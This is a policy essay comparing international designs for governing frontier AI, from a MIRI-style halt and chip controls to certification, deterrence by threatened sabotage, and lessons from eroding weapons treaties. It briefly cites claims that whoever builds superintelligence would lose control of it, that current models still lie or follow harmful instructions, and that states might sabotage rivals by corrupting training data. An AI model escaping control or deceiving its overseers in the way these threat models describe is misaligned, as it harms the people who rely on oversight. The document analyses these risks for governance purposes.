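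Controlling new chips looks easier. Delivering one of ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and the company depends on one German firm for the mirrors. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, published alongside the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that governments could halt AI chip production with fairly little monitoring while factories kept making phone chips. A hardwired pause would need more careful inspection, because inspectors would have to distinguish two kinds of AI chip. MIRI's team notes that current AI chips stand out by their large, fast memory, but a general-purpose inference chip would have that kind of memory too. The model-specific chips would probably be easier to police.

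The professors think a pause could last a decade or more, depending on factors such as how fast training becomes more efficient. They estimate that training a model well beyond today's frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips running for months or years. Suppose it now takes 300,000 chips, and intelligence agencies can reliably find any site with at least 10,000. If training efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the number of chips needed falls to 10,000 after ln(30)/ln(g) years.

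| Yearly gain in efficiency (g) | Years until 10,000 chips are enough |
|---|---|
| 1.4 | 10.1 |
| 2 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 3.1 |
| 6 | 1.9 |

By this rough calculation, detection would stay easy for a decade only if efficiency grew by about 40% a year or less, much more slowly than most estimates of recent progress. Efficiency growth might slow that much, because many past gains appeared only in very large training runs, and those runs would stop. The phase-out would also help, since a cheater would need 10,000 old chips in working order. But companies could still use inference chips to run models that do AI research, which might speed up progress again. A ten-year pause therefore seems optimistic unless governments also restrict research, as MIRI proposes.

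One objection to the proposal's desirability, which the professors raise themselves, is that the companies whose models were approved could become monopolists that governments would have to regulate. Another objection is that if someone later found a dangerous flaw in a model built into a chip, the company could not retrain the model and would have to replace the chip.

### Could a halt last?

A halt could give the largest reward to whoever broke it. Once everyone else has stopped, even a slow secret project can overtake them and extend its lead, whereas in an open race it would have to keep up with rivals that are improving too. This feasibility objection applies to both the MIRI draft and the hardwired pause. MIRI's team estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the limits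 elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

The Berkeley professors reply that governments would be playing a repeated game, in which monitoring would probably reveal a cheater, who would then lose more from the collapse of the agreement than it had gained. As the model in the previous section showed, this deterrent works only if the cheater does not keep a lasting advantage. MIRI's team replies that there would be no such advantage, because whoever built a superintelligence would lose control of it. That would deter a leader who believed it. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher, who worked on the draft, accepts that inspectors would struggle to tell benign AI activity from dangerous activity.

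*AI breakout time*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, suggests designing a pause around the time a party would need to break out. Its precedent is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which limited enrichment so that Iran would need about a year to produce enough material for a bomb. The essay attributes that deal's collapse mostly to politics rather than to this part of its design. For AI, the surest way to lengthen breakout time would be to dismantle the chips and the factories that make them. MIRI's team thinks a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them, but is not convinced that this delay would justify losing everything the chips do now.

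Neither the US nor the Chinese government has accepted a slowdown in AI development. MIRI's team said the same in mid-2025, and little has changed since. President Trump has ruled out a slowdown, and Xi has not offered to stop training frontier models.

MIRI's team answers that governments could begin with smaller steps, and sketches one possible path to its agreement. The United States and China would first make a joint declaration and start sharing some information. They would then set up secure channels and notify each other before large training runs, and only after that negotiate limits. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September would fit the second stage.

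Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called stopping the technology untenable because rivals would carry on, though he has also said he would prefer a slower pace if possible. The usual version of this feasibility objection is that the United States and China are each too afraid of falling behind. The Berkeley professors respond by pointing to the narrow supply chain, the scale of the training runs and the history of nuclear agreements, but concede that leaders in both countries may lack the patience. They leave the question of whether a pause is desirable to policymakers.

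### Would a halt be worth its cost?

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicted that powerful AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years. If he is right, then during a long halt many people would die of diseases that doctors could otherwise have cured. The United States would also give up its lead, which matters to those who want democracies to develop the technology first.

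MIRI's team accepts that its agreement would sacrifice useful capabilities and impose costs on companies and investors. But it says people could still use existing models, and researchers could build specialised systems for medicine. The team weighs the remaining loss against the risk of extinction, which it says many experts put at around 10%. It also cites Amodei's own estimate of a 10 to 25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation. The team argues that society already takes strict precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

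Even a 10% risk justifies a halt only if the halt would reduce that risk, which depends on what researchers could learn in the meantime. Some companies hope to use more capable AI for alignment research. If that worked, a halt would delay the solution along with the danger. MIRI's team doubts that it would work, because the first systems able to do the research might be too weak to solve the problem or might not be trustworthy. Researchers would also have plenty to study in present models, which developers still cannot reliably stop from lying or following harmful instructions. The team thinks a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short.

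A halt could also strengthen authoritarian governments, since officials would monitor computing centres and track researchers. MIRI's team admits this but considers the alternative worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in charge of it. That argument depends on safeguards against abuse of the new powers. The draft leaves most of these safeguards to each country's own law, which would offer little protection in a country without independent courts.

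MIRI's team argues against waiting until tests reveal a clear danger, an approach close to the conditional treaty's, because by then controls on training alone may not be enough. Once a model can do much of the work of AI research, officials also have to monitor what people use it for, which is more intrusive and may be impossible to do reliably. When the team wrote in 2025, it thought existing models were not obviously capable of this. Models have improved much since then, so an agreement signed now might already need the controls on everyday use that the draft was meant to avoid.

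## Proposals for certification, supply control, deterrence and joint development

A government that would never agree to halt frontier AI development might still agree to regulate its companies, to sell chips only to countries that regulate theirs, or to train frontier models jointly with others. These designs let frontier development continue under conditions. They differ mainly in what a government could lose by refusing: a market, a supply of chips, a share in a joint project or, under one design, its data centre.

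### Certifying governments, as in aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, audits how well each government supervises its own airlines and publishes the results. It does not inspect the airlines itself, and it cannot punish anyone. But the American aviation regulator can ban a country's airlines from the United States if that country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards, and China and the European Union have related policies. A government that wants its airlines to fly to the largest markets therefore has to supervise them properly.

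*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes the same arrangement for AI. An International AI Organization would certify states, not companies. To qualify, a state would have to license the development of models above a threshold such as 10²⁴ FLOP, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. MIRI's draft would ban training at 10²⁴ FLOP, but under this proposal a developer could go ahead once it had described the project to its regulator and someone had evaluated the risks. A country too poor to build a regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its companies directly.

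Trager and colleagues suggest making trade rules a condition of certification. Certified states would refuse to import goods that had uncertified AI anywhere in their supply chain, and could also refuse to export advanced chips to uncertified states. Punishing a violator usually takes political effort, so each government is tempted to leave it to the others. If the sanctions were already in every member's law, a government would instead have to make an effort to spare the violator. However, if one or two large markets left, a series of other exits could follow.

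The precedents are encouraging, though less so than they first appear. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers rose many thousandfold. But aircraft also became much safer over those 75 years. The Financial Action Task Force, which audits national rules against money laundering, reports that compliance with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. This increase shows that governments adopted the rules, but it doesn't show whether money laundering fell.

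Aviation also shows that governments can agree quickly. In late 1944, 52 of them negotiated ICAO's founding treaty in about a month. But they all wanted international flights, which none could have without the others' consent, whereas a country can build and use AI without anyone else's permission.

The design appeals to the United States and China mainly because each country's regulators would inspect its own companies, so no foreign inspector would see how a frontier model works. The international body would still need to know something about the frontier to write good standards. For example, it could not set a sensible compute threshold without knowing how efficient the latest training methods are. A government could recommend a threshold without explaining why, but other governments would then have less reason to accept it.

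The import rule would also be difficult to enforce. An airport can turn away an aircraft, but a customs officer cannot tell whether an uncertified model helped design a circuit board. Software sold over the internet does not pass through customs, and Trager and colleagues concede that trade controls would have to evolve to cover it.

The biggest gap is AI that states build for military or intelligence use, which the scheme deliberately excludes because arms control is slower to negotiate. A government could keep its certificate while its army trained a model that no civilian regulator would license. A later paper that Trager co-wrote, *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024), supports civilian certification for purposes such as privacy and product safety but concludes that it would not stop a military race.

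### An inspectorate backed by a chip treaty

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would inspect data centres itself. Like the IAEA, it would check that frontier development was safe and secure, and help other countries share in the benefits. Its inspections would start with company documents and remote checks on chips. Site visits would come much later, as they did at the IAEA, which agreed its model for comprehensive inspections only in the early 1970s.

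A second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would enforce the agency's findings. Members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries the agency had found compliant. A country that broke the rules would lose its supply and could get it back by complying again. The treaty would need few members at first, because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the supply chain.

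Belfield argues that chips are easier to control than nuclear equipment. Each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list of dual-use goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making an advanced chip have only one to three. The controls would cover about one in every 400,000 chips produced, so they would not affect phones or cars. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a country cannot stockpile them and then ignore the treaty.

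The last point is weaker than it looks, because the treaty would protect the members' lead better than it would keep a particular dangerous capability from spreading. Suppose a country loses its supply when it has just enough chips to match the largest training runs. If the leaders' runs grow fivefold a year and training methods become three times as efficient each year, the leaders will have 225 times as much effective compute (computation adjusted for better methods) after two years. The excluded country will have nine times as much as it started with, from better methods alone. It will be far behind the leaders but well past the frontier at the time of the cutoff. Belfield accepts that the design would lose much of its value if algorithms improve enough or if developers learn to train large models across scattered sites.

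He wants governments to build the treaty in stages. They would first register every advanced chip, which could start with reports from six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC. They would then record each change of owner, so that whoever last held a missing chip is responsible for it. Later chips could include features such as multiparty control, in which a large training run starts only after every party has approved it with a cryptographic key. Governments would tie sales to the agency's findings only in the last stage.

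The agency was supposed to grow out of the AI summits, where governments would agree on risk thresholds and turn them into standards. They have not done so and that process has stalled, but the registry does not depend on it.

China is the hardest problem. Belfield thinks an agency without China is more likely than one with it, because of general hostility, Chinese anger over American chip controls, and American fear of espionage. He points out that his treaty would at least offer China a way to earn access to chips, which the existing controls do not. That offer loses value as China's own chip industry improves. And if Chinese companies outside the system keep publishing strong models, a country that fails its inspection can download those models and not need the chips to train its own.

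The treaty would also divide countries into suppliers and those that must ask to be supplied. Belfield expects large buyers without strong AI rules, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, to resent this. Their money would make them tempting customers for any supplier willing to bend the treaty's rules.

### A few developers or only one

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare two ways of limiting how many actors have advanced AI. The first, which they call NPT+, would restrict it to a small club of major powers. Members would deny the technology to everyone else, agree on how to use it, and compensate the excluded countries, for instance by letting them use models over the internet without giving them the weights. The second, an international monopoly, would give all frontier development to a single body.

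NPT+ requires little of the strongest states, which is its main advantage. The paper finds no clear case in which major powers accepted verified limits on developing a powerful military technology that had no substitute. They gave up biological weapons when they had nuclear ones. They limited missile defences by treaty in 1972, when such defences hardly worked, and the United States left the treaty once the defences looked more promising. A club can also do much of its monitoring at borders, where it is less intrusive. Members also have less to fear from a cheater, since the tenth country to get a nuclear bomb changes the balance of power far less than the first did.

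Such clubs tend to weaken from within. Companies in member countries want to sell to excluded customers, and member governments make exceptions for friendly countries. The danger that justified the club may also seem to fade. After the Cold War, Western governments replaced their strict committee on exports to communist countries with the looser Wassenaar Arrangement.

Whether a club is enough depends largely on whether the danger levels off. Once both superpowers could retaliate after any nuclear attack, another warhead was worth little to either, so they could agree to cap their arsenals. AI might follow the same pattern if researchers learn to build a class of safe systems and nobody gains much by going beyond it. But if developers can always gain an advantage by taking the next risk, the members of a club of three will keep taking risks.

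To illustrate the difference, suppose each developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in the first year, independently of the others. The table gives the chance of at least one catastrophe within 20 years.

| Developers | Risk stays at 1% a year | Risk halves every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 2% |
| 3 | 45% | 6% |
| 10 | 87% | 18% |

The 1% figure is invented, and a monopoly might be more or less careful than a company with competitors. But if the risk falls quickly, going from ten developers to three removes most of the danger, and going from three to one removes little more. If the risk does not fall, even a monopoly is dangerous unless it slows down, which it could do more safely than a company with rivals.

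The idea of a monopoly comes from the Acheson–Lilienthal report of 1946, which the Baruch Plan drew on. An AI version would control the supply of advanced chips instead of uranium. Any large cluster outside the monopoly would break the rules, so inspectors would not have to work out what it was for. If the members pooled enough resources, others might also give up trying to compete.

However, a rival could do harm without catching up. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers at a small drug company in North Carolina used AI to search for toxic molecules and had 40,000 candidates within hours. If modest AI could help someone make a biological weapon, the monopoly would have to be combined with controls on much smaller systems.

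Whoever controlled the monopoly could also use its enormous power against everyone else. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that training runs could require keys from several governments, and that the data centres could be built where any major power could destroy them with conventional weapons. Poorer countries would have particular reason to doubt such guarantees. A country with a large lead might refuse to join because it would have to give up that lead, whereas the Baruch Plan failed because the country that was behind refused. The paper concludes that nobody can yet tell whether a club, a monopoly or verified limits would be the most feasible.

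### Joint laboratories among allies

People who favour shared development often point to CERN, the European physics laboratory, whose members pooled money because no single university or small country could afford its particle accelerators. Belfield thinks the cost argument applies to AI, but that the comparison is otherwise misleading because CERN's research has little military value. He prefers a comparison with the F-35 fighter programme, in which the United States leads and allies get access to technology according to what they contribute.

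In Belfield's version, the American government, its allies and the leading companies would build one set of very large data centres and eventually merge the remaining frontier projects into it. Allies would get a say and a share of the benefits, while the United States would get money, energy and secure access to Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories. If excluded, allies could in theory withhold these and start their own project, but Belfield doubts that Japan, South Korea or Taiwan would risk losing American protection.

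He ranks this partnership against a private project and a purely national one on seven criteria. The partnership comes first on five, including safety and peacefulness, second on security against theft, and last on feasibility. The rankings are his judgements, and the one for peacefulness is easy to dispute because Beijing might see little difference between an American project and one that also included Britain and Japan. Companies that expect large profits from their own models would also need a good reason to hand over their most important work.

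### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to attack any project that seems likely to give one state dominance, because its owner could dictate terms to everyone else if it succeeded and would endanger everyone if it lost control of the system. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already exists. The standoff requires no formal agreement, because it depends only on each state believing that others will sabotage an open bid for superintelligence.

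The attacks would escalate in steps. Spies would first learn what a rival was building. Hackers or bribed employees might then corrupt the training data or make chips fail. If that failed, a state could openly attack the cooling or power supply, and finally bomb the data centre or threaten something else its rival valued. Moving a data centre underground would not help much, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, because construction would take three to five times as long, cost a total of several hundred billion dollars, and leave the site open to hackers and insiders.

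They accept that the standoff needs upkeep. They propose that governments agree on what each step means, build data centres away from cities, promise not to fortify them, and keep chips from reckless regimes. Governments would also allow inspections that distinguish projects aimed at dominance from ordinary commercial services. Deterrence could support the other designs here, because a government that fears sabotage has a reason to let inspectors in, and other governments can penalize it if it refuses.

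Critics doubt that the standoff would be stable. Soon after the proposal appeared, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND questioned its nuclear comparison. Under mutual assured destruction, a state threatens to respond to an attack, whereas the sabotage scheme has it threaten to strike first, against a laboratory, because of what might be produced there. The victim may be a nuclear power with strong reason to retaliate.

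In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that governments could miss a breakthrough or think they had seen one that had not happened. A missile launch is hard to mistake, but progress towards superintelligence has no such clear sign. The difficulty can be put in a formula. Suppose a rival thinks that a project has a probability p of leading to disaster for it, at a loss of L. An attack works with probability e and costs C, including any retaliation. The rival gains by attacking when

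p · e · L > C.

With L = 100, C = 20 and e = 0.8, the rival attacks once p exceeds 25%. If sabotage is only half as likely to work, the rival waits until p exceeds 50%. To avoid an attack, the developer has to know the rival's private estimate of each of these numbers. If the developer thinks the rival puts p at 10% when the rival actually puts it at 30%, the developer will continue and the rival will attack, although both believe they are acting prudently.

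Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs often fail for innocent reasons, which would hide secret sabotage. But a developer that mistakes sabotage for a bug receives no warning, and developers may blame ordinary bugs on a state that did nothing and retaliate against it. Sabotage may also only delay a developer. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the paper cites as a model, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, but Iran went on enriching uranium.

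The reply to these critics is that other arrangements are no safer. Hendrycks and colleagues think that states would break a treaty that had no threat of force behind it, and that a single country's rush to superintelligence would provoke its rivals anyway. This is a reasonable case for taking the risk of sabotage seriously, but it does not show that the risk will produce restraint. The threat is most credible against a project that needs one enormous data centre for a year or more. If better methods allow smaller and faster projects, rivals will have less to see and less time to act, and may decide to strike early.

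### Many institutions and no centre

The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts that AI will be governed by separate institutions, rather than a single body, for different tasks: assessing the science, setting standards, sharing the benefits, and protecting collective security. Each institution could have its own members. For example, the whole UN might discuss poor countries' access to AI, while a few states with advanced AI dealt with military risks and companies helped write technical standards. Many of the obligations would be voluntary at first.

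This design is the easiest to start, since governments can act on one issue without waiting for agreement on the rest. Its model is climate policy, which combines treaties, a scientific panel, development funds and networks of cities. The paper treats cyberspace as a warning, because disagreement among the major powers there has left its rules extremely fragmented.

Events since 2024 have largely matched the prediction. Nobody is in charge of the various summits, UN bodies and agreements on AI, and they have done far more about science and general principles than about collective security. The Carnegie Endowment paper foresaw such gaps and recommends agreeing on common principles early and including rivals where possible. That would make the institutions more consistent, but it would not give any of them a way to penalise governments that ignore rules.

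A regime complex could still include several of the stricter designs at once. A group of chip suppliers might run one part and a certification body another, and if one failed, the other could continue.

### Conditions set by middle powers

Countries that do not lead in AI still have customers whom the leading companies want. LaForge and Orr want a coalition of such countries at the next AI summit. Its members could allow into their markets only models whose developers met the coalition's standards. This would put into practice the part of certification that restricts imports, and the members do not need American or Chinese permission to regulate their own markets.

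Europe has done something similar with privacy. Apple, Google and others adopted the EU's data protection rules to keep their European customers, and Trager and colleagues report that the rules have affected company policies and government regulation in at least 120 countries. If several big markets required the same tests as the EU's AI Act, running them once would cost a company less than negotiating with each country.

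A developer could respond by keeping its strongest model out of those markets or selling a weaker version there. Customers in those markets would then bear much of the rule's burden, and their governments would come under pressure to relax it. The US might also retaliate with tariffs. More importantly, a company can cause harm with a model it has never sold, as OpenAI did at Hugging Face. To prevent that, middle powers would have to demand evidence about how a company trains and tests its models at home, and the company's government might forbid it to provide that evidence. A rule about sales would also do little to constrain a foreign laboratory that gives its weights away.

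Among these countries, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have a stronger tool than their markets, because they make products that nobody can build frontier chips without. Using this leverage against the United States would be a far more serious step than regulating a product, and Japan and South Korea's dependence on American protection makes it unlikely.

### How far the nuclear analogy holds

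Several of these designs draw on nuclear history. Critics cited in Hatz's 2025 review object that AI is digital, mostly private, useful everywhere and quick to change. Belfield responds to the point about AI being digital that although a finished model is a file, training it is a physical process. He estimates that by 2030 a frontier training run could use 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. On this view, training resembles uranium enrichment, a large industrial process that depends on scarce equipment.

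That part of the comparison holds as long as dangerous models need very large runs. It no longer applies once the run ends, because anyone with access can then copy the model. An AI agency would therefore have to prevent a violation during training.

The nuclear bargain of access in return for inspection also partly applies to AI, since an AI agency could offer chips, models and training to countries that accept its safety rules. But these have far more civilian uses than a reactor, so countries left out would lose more and try harder to get around the controls.

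Private ownership is a smaller obstacle than it first appears, because governments already inspect private nuclear plants, airlines and drug factories.

The comparison with nuclear arms control is weakest on who has to submit to inspection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts the five recognised nuclear powers, which shared an interest in keeping others from joining them. With frontier AI, the facilities that most need checking are in the United States and China, so an agency that followed the IAEA model and exempted both countries would miss most of the danger. The two governments share an interest in keeping dangerous models away from terrorists, and the nuclear precedent is a better guide to an agreement on that than to one that restrains the two countries themselves.

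| Design | What it controls | States that must join | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdictional certification | national regulation of civilian AI | most large markets | a large market leaves, or the race moves into military AI |
| AI agency with the Secure Chips Agreement | advanced chips and large data centres | the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea | China makes its own chips, or training needs fewer |
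| NPT+ | spread beyond a few major powers | the United States and China | members supply their friends, or race one another |
| International monopoly | all frontier training | the United States, China and the chip suppliers | the leader refuses to join, or one state captures the body |
| Allied joint project | frontier training among American allies | the United States and its main allies | companies stay out, or China treats it as a threat |
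| Threatened sabotage | attempts at dominance through AI | none, but the United States and China must both find the threat credible | a missed or imagined breakthrough leads to an attack |
| Regime complex | a different object for each institution | varies by institution | security is left to voluntary promises |
| Market access set by middle powers | models sold in their markets | the EU and several other large markets | developers withhold models, or cause harm before selling them |

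## How weapons regimes erode and what slows it

Weapons treaties have already failed in several of the ways these designs could fail. Since 2014, Syria's former government has gassed its own citizens after joining the treaty against chemical weapons, the last two nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia have ended, and five European countries have left the landmine ban. Finnemore and Sikkink's model of a norm's life cycle ends once people take the norm for granted, and for about ten years few political scientists studied how norms might erode after that.

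### Do norms die?

Panke and Petersohn (2012) argue that norms disappear when violations go unpunished. One state breaks a norm, others see that it wasn't punished and do the same, and eventually nobody calls the practice a violation. One of their cases is submarine warfare. A 1936 protocol required submarines to bring a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship. Germany, Britain and the United States all ignored it during the Second World War. At Nuremberg, the judges found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the protocol but did not count this towards his sentence, because the Allies had done the same.

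Panke and Petersohn (2016), in *Norm challenges and norm death*, expect a challenged norm to change only if its challengers are stronger than its defenders. The result then depends on the norm's wording. Governments can reinterpret a vague norm to cover less, but they cannot do this with a precise one, so strong challengers abolish it if circumstances change.

Ryder McKeown's 2009 explanation starts with a powerful state. Political scientist Charli Carpenter's blog post *death to norms* (Duck of Minerva, 2012) describes how McKeown added a stage of "norm regress" to the life cycle of norms to account for American interrogation methods after September 2001. In his view, the Bush administration both broke the norm against torture and campaigned against it, much as activists had campaigned against landmines. Its campaign turned a humanitarian issue back into a security one.

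Carpenter finds McKeown's idea valuable but the evidence thin. She argues that McKeown relied on the apathy of the American public, when the reaction of other governments would have been a better test. She also asks whether a violation damages the norm or mainly the violator's reputation. If McKeown is right, human rights groups take a risk when they press a government to explain a secret practice, because the government may respond by openly claiming the right to continue it.

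*Things We Lost in the Fire* (Deitelhoff and Zimmermann 2013, the working-paper version of an article published in 2020) argues that the effect of a dispute over a norm depends on what the dispute is about. Disputes over application concern whether the norm covers a particular situation and what it requires there. They are normal, because nobody can foresee every case when drafting a norm, and they usually make the norm clearer. A dispute over validity is about whether states should follow the norm at all. If it persists, violations spread and other states stop condemning them.

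Their example of decline is the ban on commercial whaling. Japan hunted for years under an exception for scientific research, and the dispute gradually moved from the exception to the ban itself. In 2019, six years after the working paper described this shift, Japan left the International Whaling Commission and resumed commercial hunting. *International Norm Disputes* (Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues, 2023) tested the distinction on six cases, including torture, privateering and the slave trade, and found that it held. In the four modern cases, governments began to dispute a norm's validity when they thought international institutions treated them unfairly. In the two historical cases, the power of the challengers mattered more.

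Percy and Sandholtz (2022) argue in *Why norms rarely die* that most reports of dead norms are mistaken. They re-examine four norms that were supposed to have died, including the rules on submarine warfare and the ban on torture, and find that the norms became obsolete, changed or were replaced by others. In their view, norms survive many violations because each belongs to a larger structure of law and belief. For example, *How Norms Die*, an essay on American security policy, notes that the torture ban was arguably revived in 2009, when President Obama prohibited cruel treatment of detainees.

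However, Percy and Sandholtz require a norm to "cease to exist in any form" before they call it dead. A government planning its defences would care more about whether its rivals still obey the norm. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025) finds that researchers who measure different things, such as legal status, compliance or agreement among states, often reach competing conclusions. So it helps to ask separately whether states still behave as a norm requires, whether they still treat it as binding, and whether only the text remains.

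### Leaving lawfully: the landmine ban

No country had left the landmine ban before 2025. That year Latvia, Lithuania and Estonia gave notice of withdrawal on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025). All five cited the threat from Russia, which never joined and has used mines extensively in Ukraine since its full-scale invasion. Each withdrawal took effect six months after the notice, so Poland, the last of the five, was out by late February 2026.

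Almost every weapons treaty allows members to leave, because few governments would sign one they could not leave. Drafters can only make leaving slower and more awkward.

| Treaty | Notice | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | "extraordinary events" that jeopardise the state's "supreme interests" |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | the same |
| INF Treaty | 6 months | the same |
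| Landmine ban | 6 months | a full explanation; no exit during a war |
| Montreal Protocol | 1 year | at least four years of obligations first |

The "supreme interests" condition is weak because each government judges its own interests. Notice periods are also open to abuse. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1993, then suspended the withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. When it withdrew in January 2003, it claimed that only one day of the notice period remained.

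A notice period gives other members time to change a government's mind. In the landmine case, at least 22 of them expressed concern, as did the UN secretary-general and more than 100 Nobel laureates, but none of the five countries reconsidered. The delay had little effect on them because none of them had mines ready to lay. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland intends to buy almost 15 million mines from domestic manufacturers, starting this year, and that Finland plans to start producing one million in 2028.

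A country that is at war when its withdrawal notice runs out stays bound by the landmine ban until the war ends. Ukraine's president signed a decree to leave the treaty in June 2025, but this clause would have kept Ukraine bound while the war continued. In July the government announced instead that it was suspending the treaty for the duration of the war. The treaty does not allow suspension. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that Ukraine has since acquired, produced and used anti-personnel mines, including some delivered by drone.

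So the clause kept Ukraine legally bound but did not change what its army did. It also gives a government that expects a war a reason to leave before the war starts, as five of Russia's neighbours did. Without the clause, though, any member could drop the ban in wartime, when it is supposed to protect civilians.

The mine ban is in better condition than these events suggest. The treaty has 162 members, and three countries joined in the period that Human Rights Watch covers. One of them, Lebanon, joined in May 2026 during an armed conflict, after years of saying that its security situation prevented it from doing so (Human Rights Watch, *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty*, 2026). Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed. But the ban has lost influence over behaviour along Russia's western border, where members most wanted to use mines.

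Casualty figures are a poor guide to how far the ban on antipersonnel mines has eroded. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, 10% more than the year before. But about half of these casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, according to Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel*, and neither country has ever joined the treaty.

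### A breach and a rival outside the treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. By mid-1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 of them under mutual inspection. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided.

According to American intelligence, Russia began testing a cruise missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in the late 2000s. The United States publicly accused it in 2014. Russia denied the charge and accused the United States of breaching the treaty too, including by installing missile-defence launchers in Romania that Russia said could fire cruise missiles. The treaty had a joint commission for such disputes, but it could decide nothing unless both sides agreed. In January 2019 Russia showed journalists the missile's canister and said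 the missile's range was 480 km, just below the 500 km at which the ban began. The United States gave notice of withdrawal on 2 February, and the treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later the American military tested a ground-launched missile that the treaty would have banned.

Apart from any cheating, both governments also had a reason to leave because other countries could still build the missiles the treaty banned. Vladimir Putin complained about this in 2007, and that October Washington and Moscow jointly invited the rest of the world to join the treaty, without success. In 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told Congress that about 95% of China's missile force would break the treaty if China belonged to it. President Trump named China as well as Russia when he announced his plan to withdraw.

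Unlike the INF Treaty, the naval treaties of the 1930s had a provision for rivals outside them. Their "escalator clause" let a member exceed its limits if an outsider's shipbuilding threatened it, as long as it told the other members, who could then do the same. Japan had left the system by the end of 1936 and would not reveal its plans. In 1938 Britain, France and the United States used the clause to raise the maximum size of a battleship from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. This kept them under a common, though higher, limit for another year. A similar clause in the INF Treaty might have let the United States match China's missiles in Asia while it and Russia kept such missiles out of Europe, although the clause would not have dealt with the Russian missile already there.

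Almost nothing of the INF Treaty survives, though neither the United States nor Russia has rebuilt its Cold War arsenal of the missiles the treaty banned. Russia promised not to be the first to deploy such missiles, but dropped that promise in August 2025.

**New START.** The last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, New START, took effect in 2011. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed each 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year into its war in Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation but said it would keep to the limits. The treaty therefore lost its verification three years before it ended, while the declared limits remained.

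New START was set to last ten years and allowed one extension of up to five, which the US and Russian presidents used in 2021. Any further extension would have required a new agreement. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did too, but the treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) notes that the two largest arsenals now have no agreed limits for the first time in over fifty years.

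An expiry date ensures that governments review an agreement, but the agreement ends if they do nothing. New START also left out a rival, China. The first Trump administration at first refused to extend the treaty unless China joined, and China's arsenal has grown quickly since. Now that New START has expired, nothing obliges the United States or Russia to stay below the old limits, and neither can send inspectors to check whether the other does. Their deployments will change more slowly than their legal obligations did, because loading stored warheads onto existing missiles takes months or years.

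### Proven violation without effective punishment: Syria

In August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus. The United States threatened to bomb Syria. Under a deal between the United States and Russia, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September and gave up its declared stockpile. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the convention's inspectorate, monitored the removal. Attacks with chlorine started again in April 2014, two months before ships carried away the last of about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals.

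There was enough proof to act against the Syrian government. Joint UN and OPCW investigators found it responsible for several chlorine attacks and a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. The Global Public Policy Institute, a research group in Berlin, counted 336 chemical attacks during the war and attributed about 98% of them to the government.

When a member breaks the Chemical Weapons Convention, the others can suspend its rights, recommend collective sanctions or refer serious cases to the UN Security Council. In 2013 the Council resolved to impose penalties if Syria broke its disarmament deal. But Russia and China vetoed sanctions in February 2017, and that autumn Russia vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base in April 2017 and, with Britain and France, at chemical weapons sites a year later. Large attacks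 became rare after the second round of strikes, but by then the government was winning the war and needed them less.

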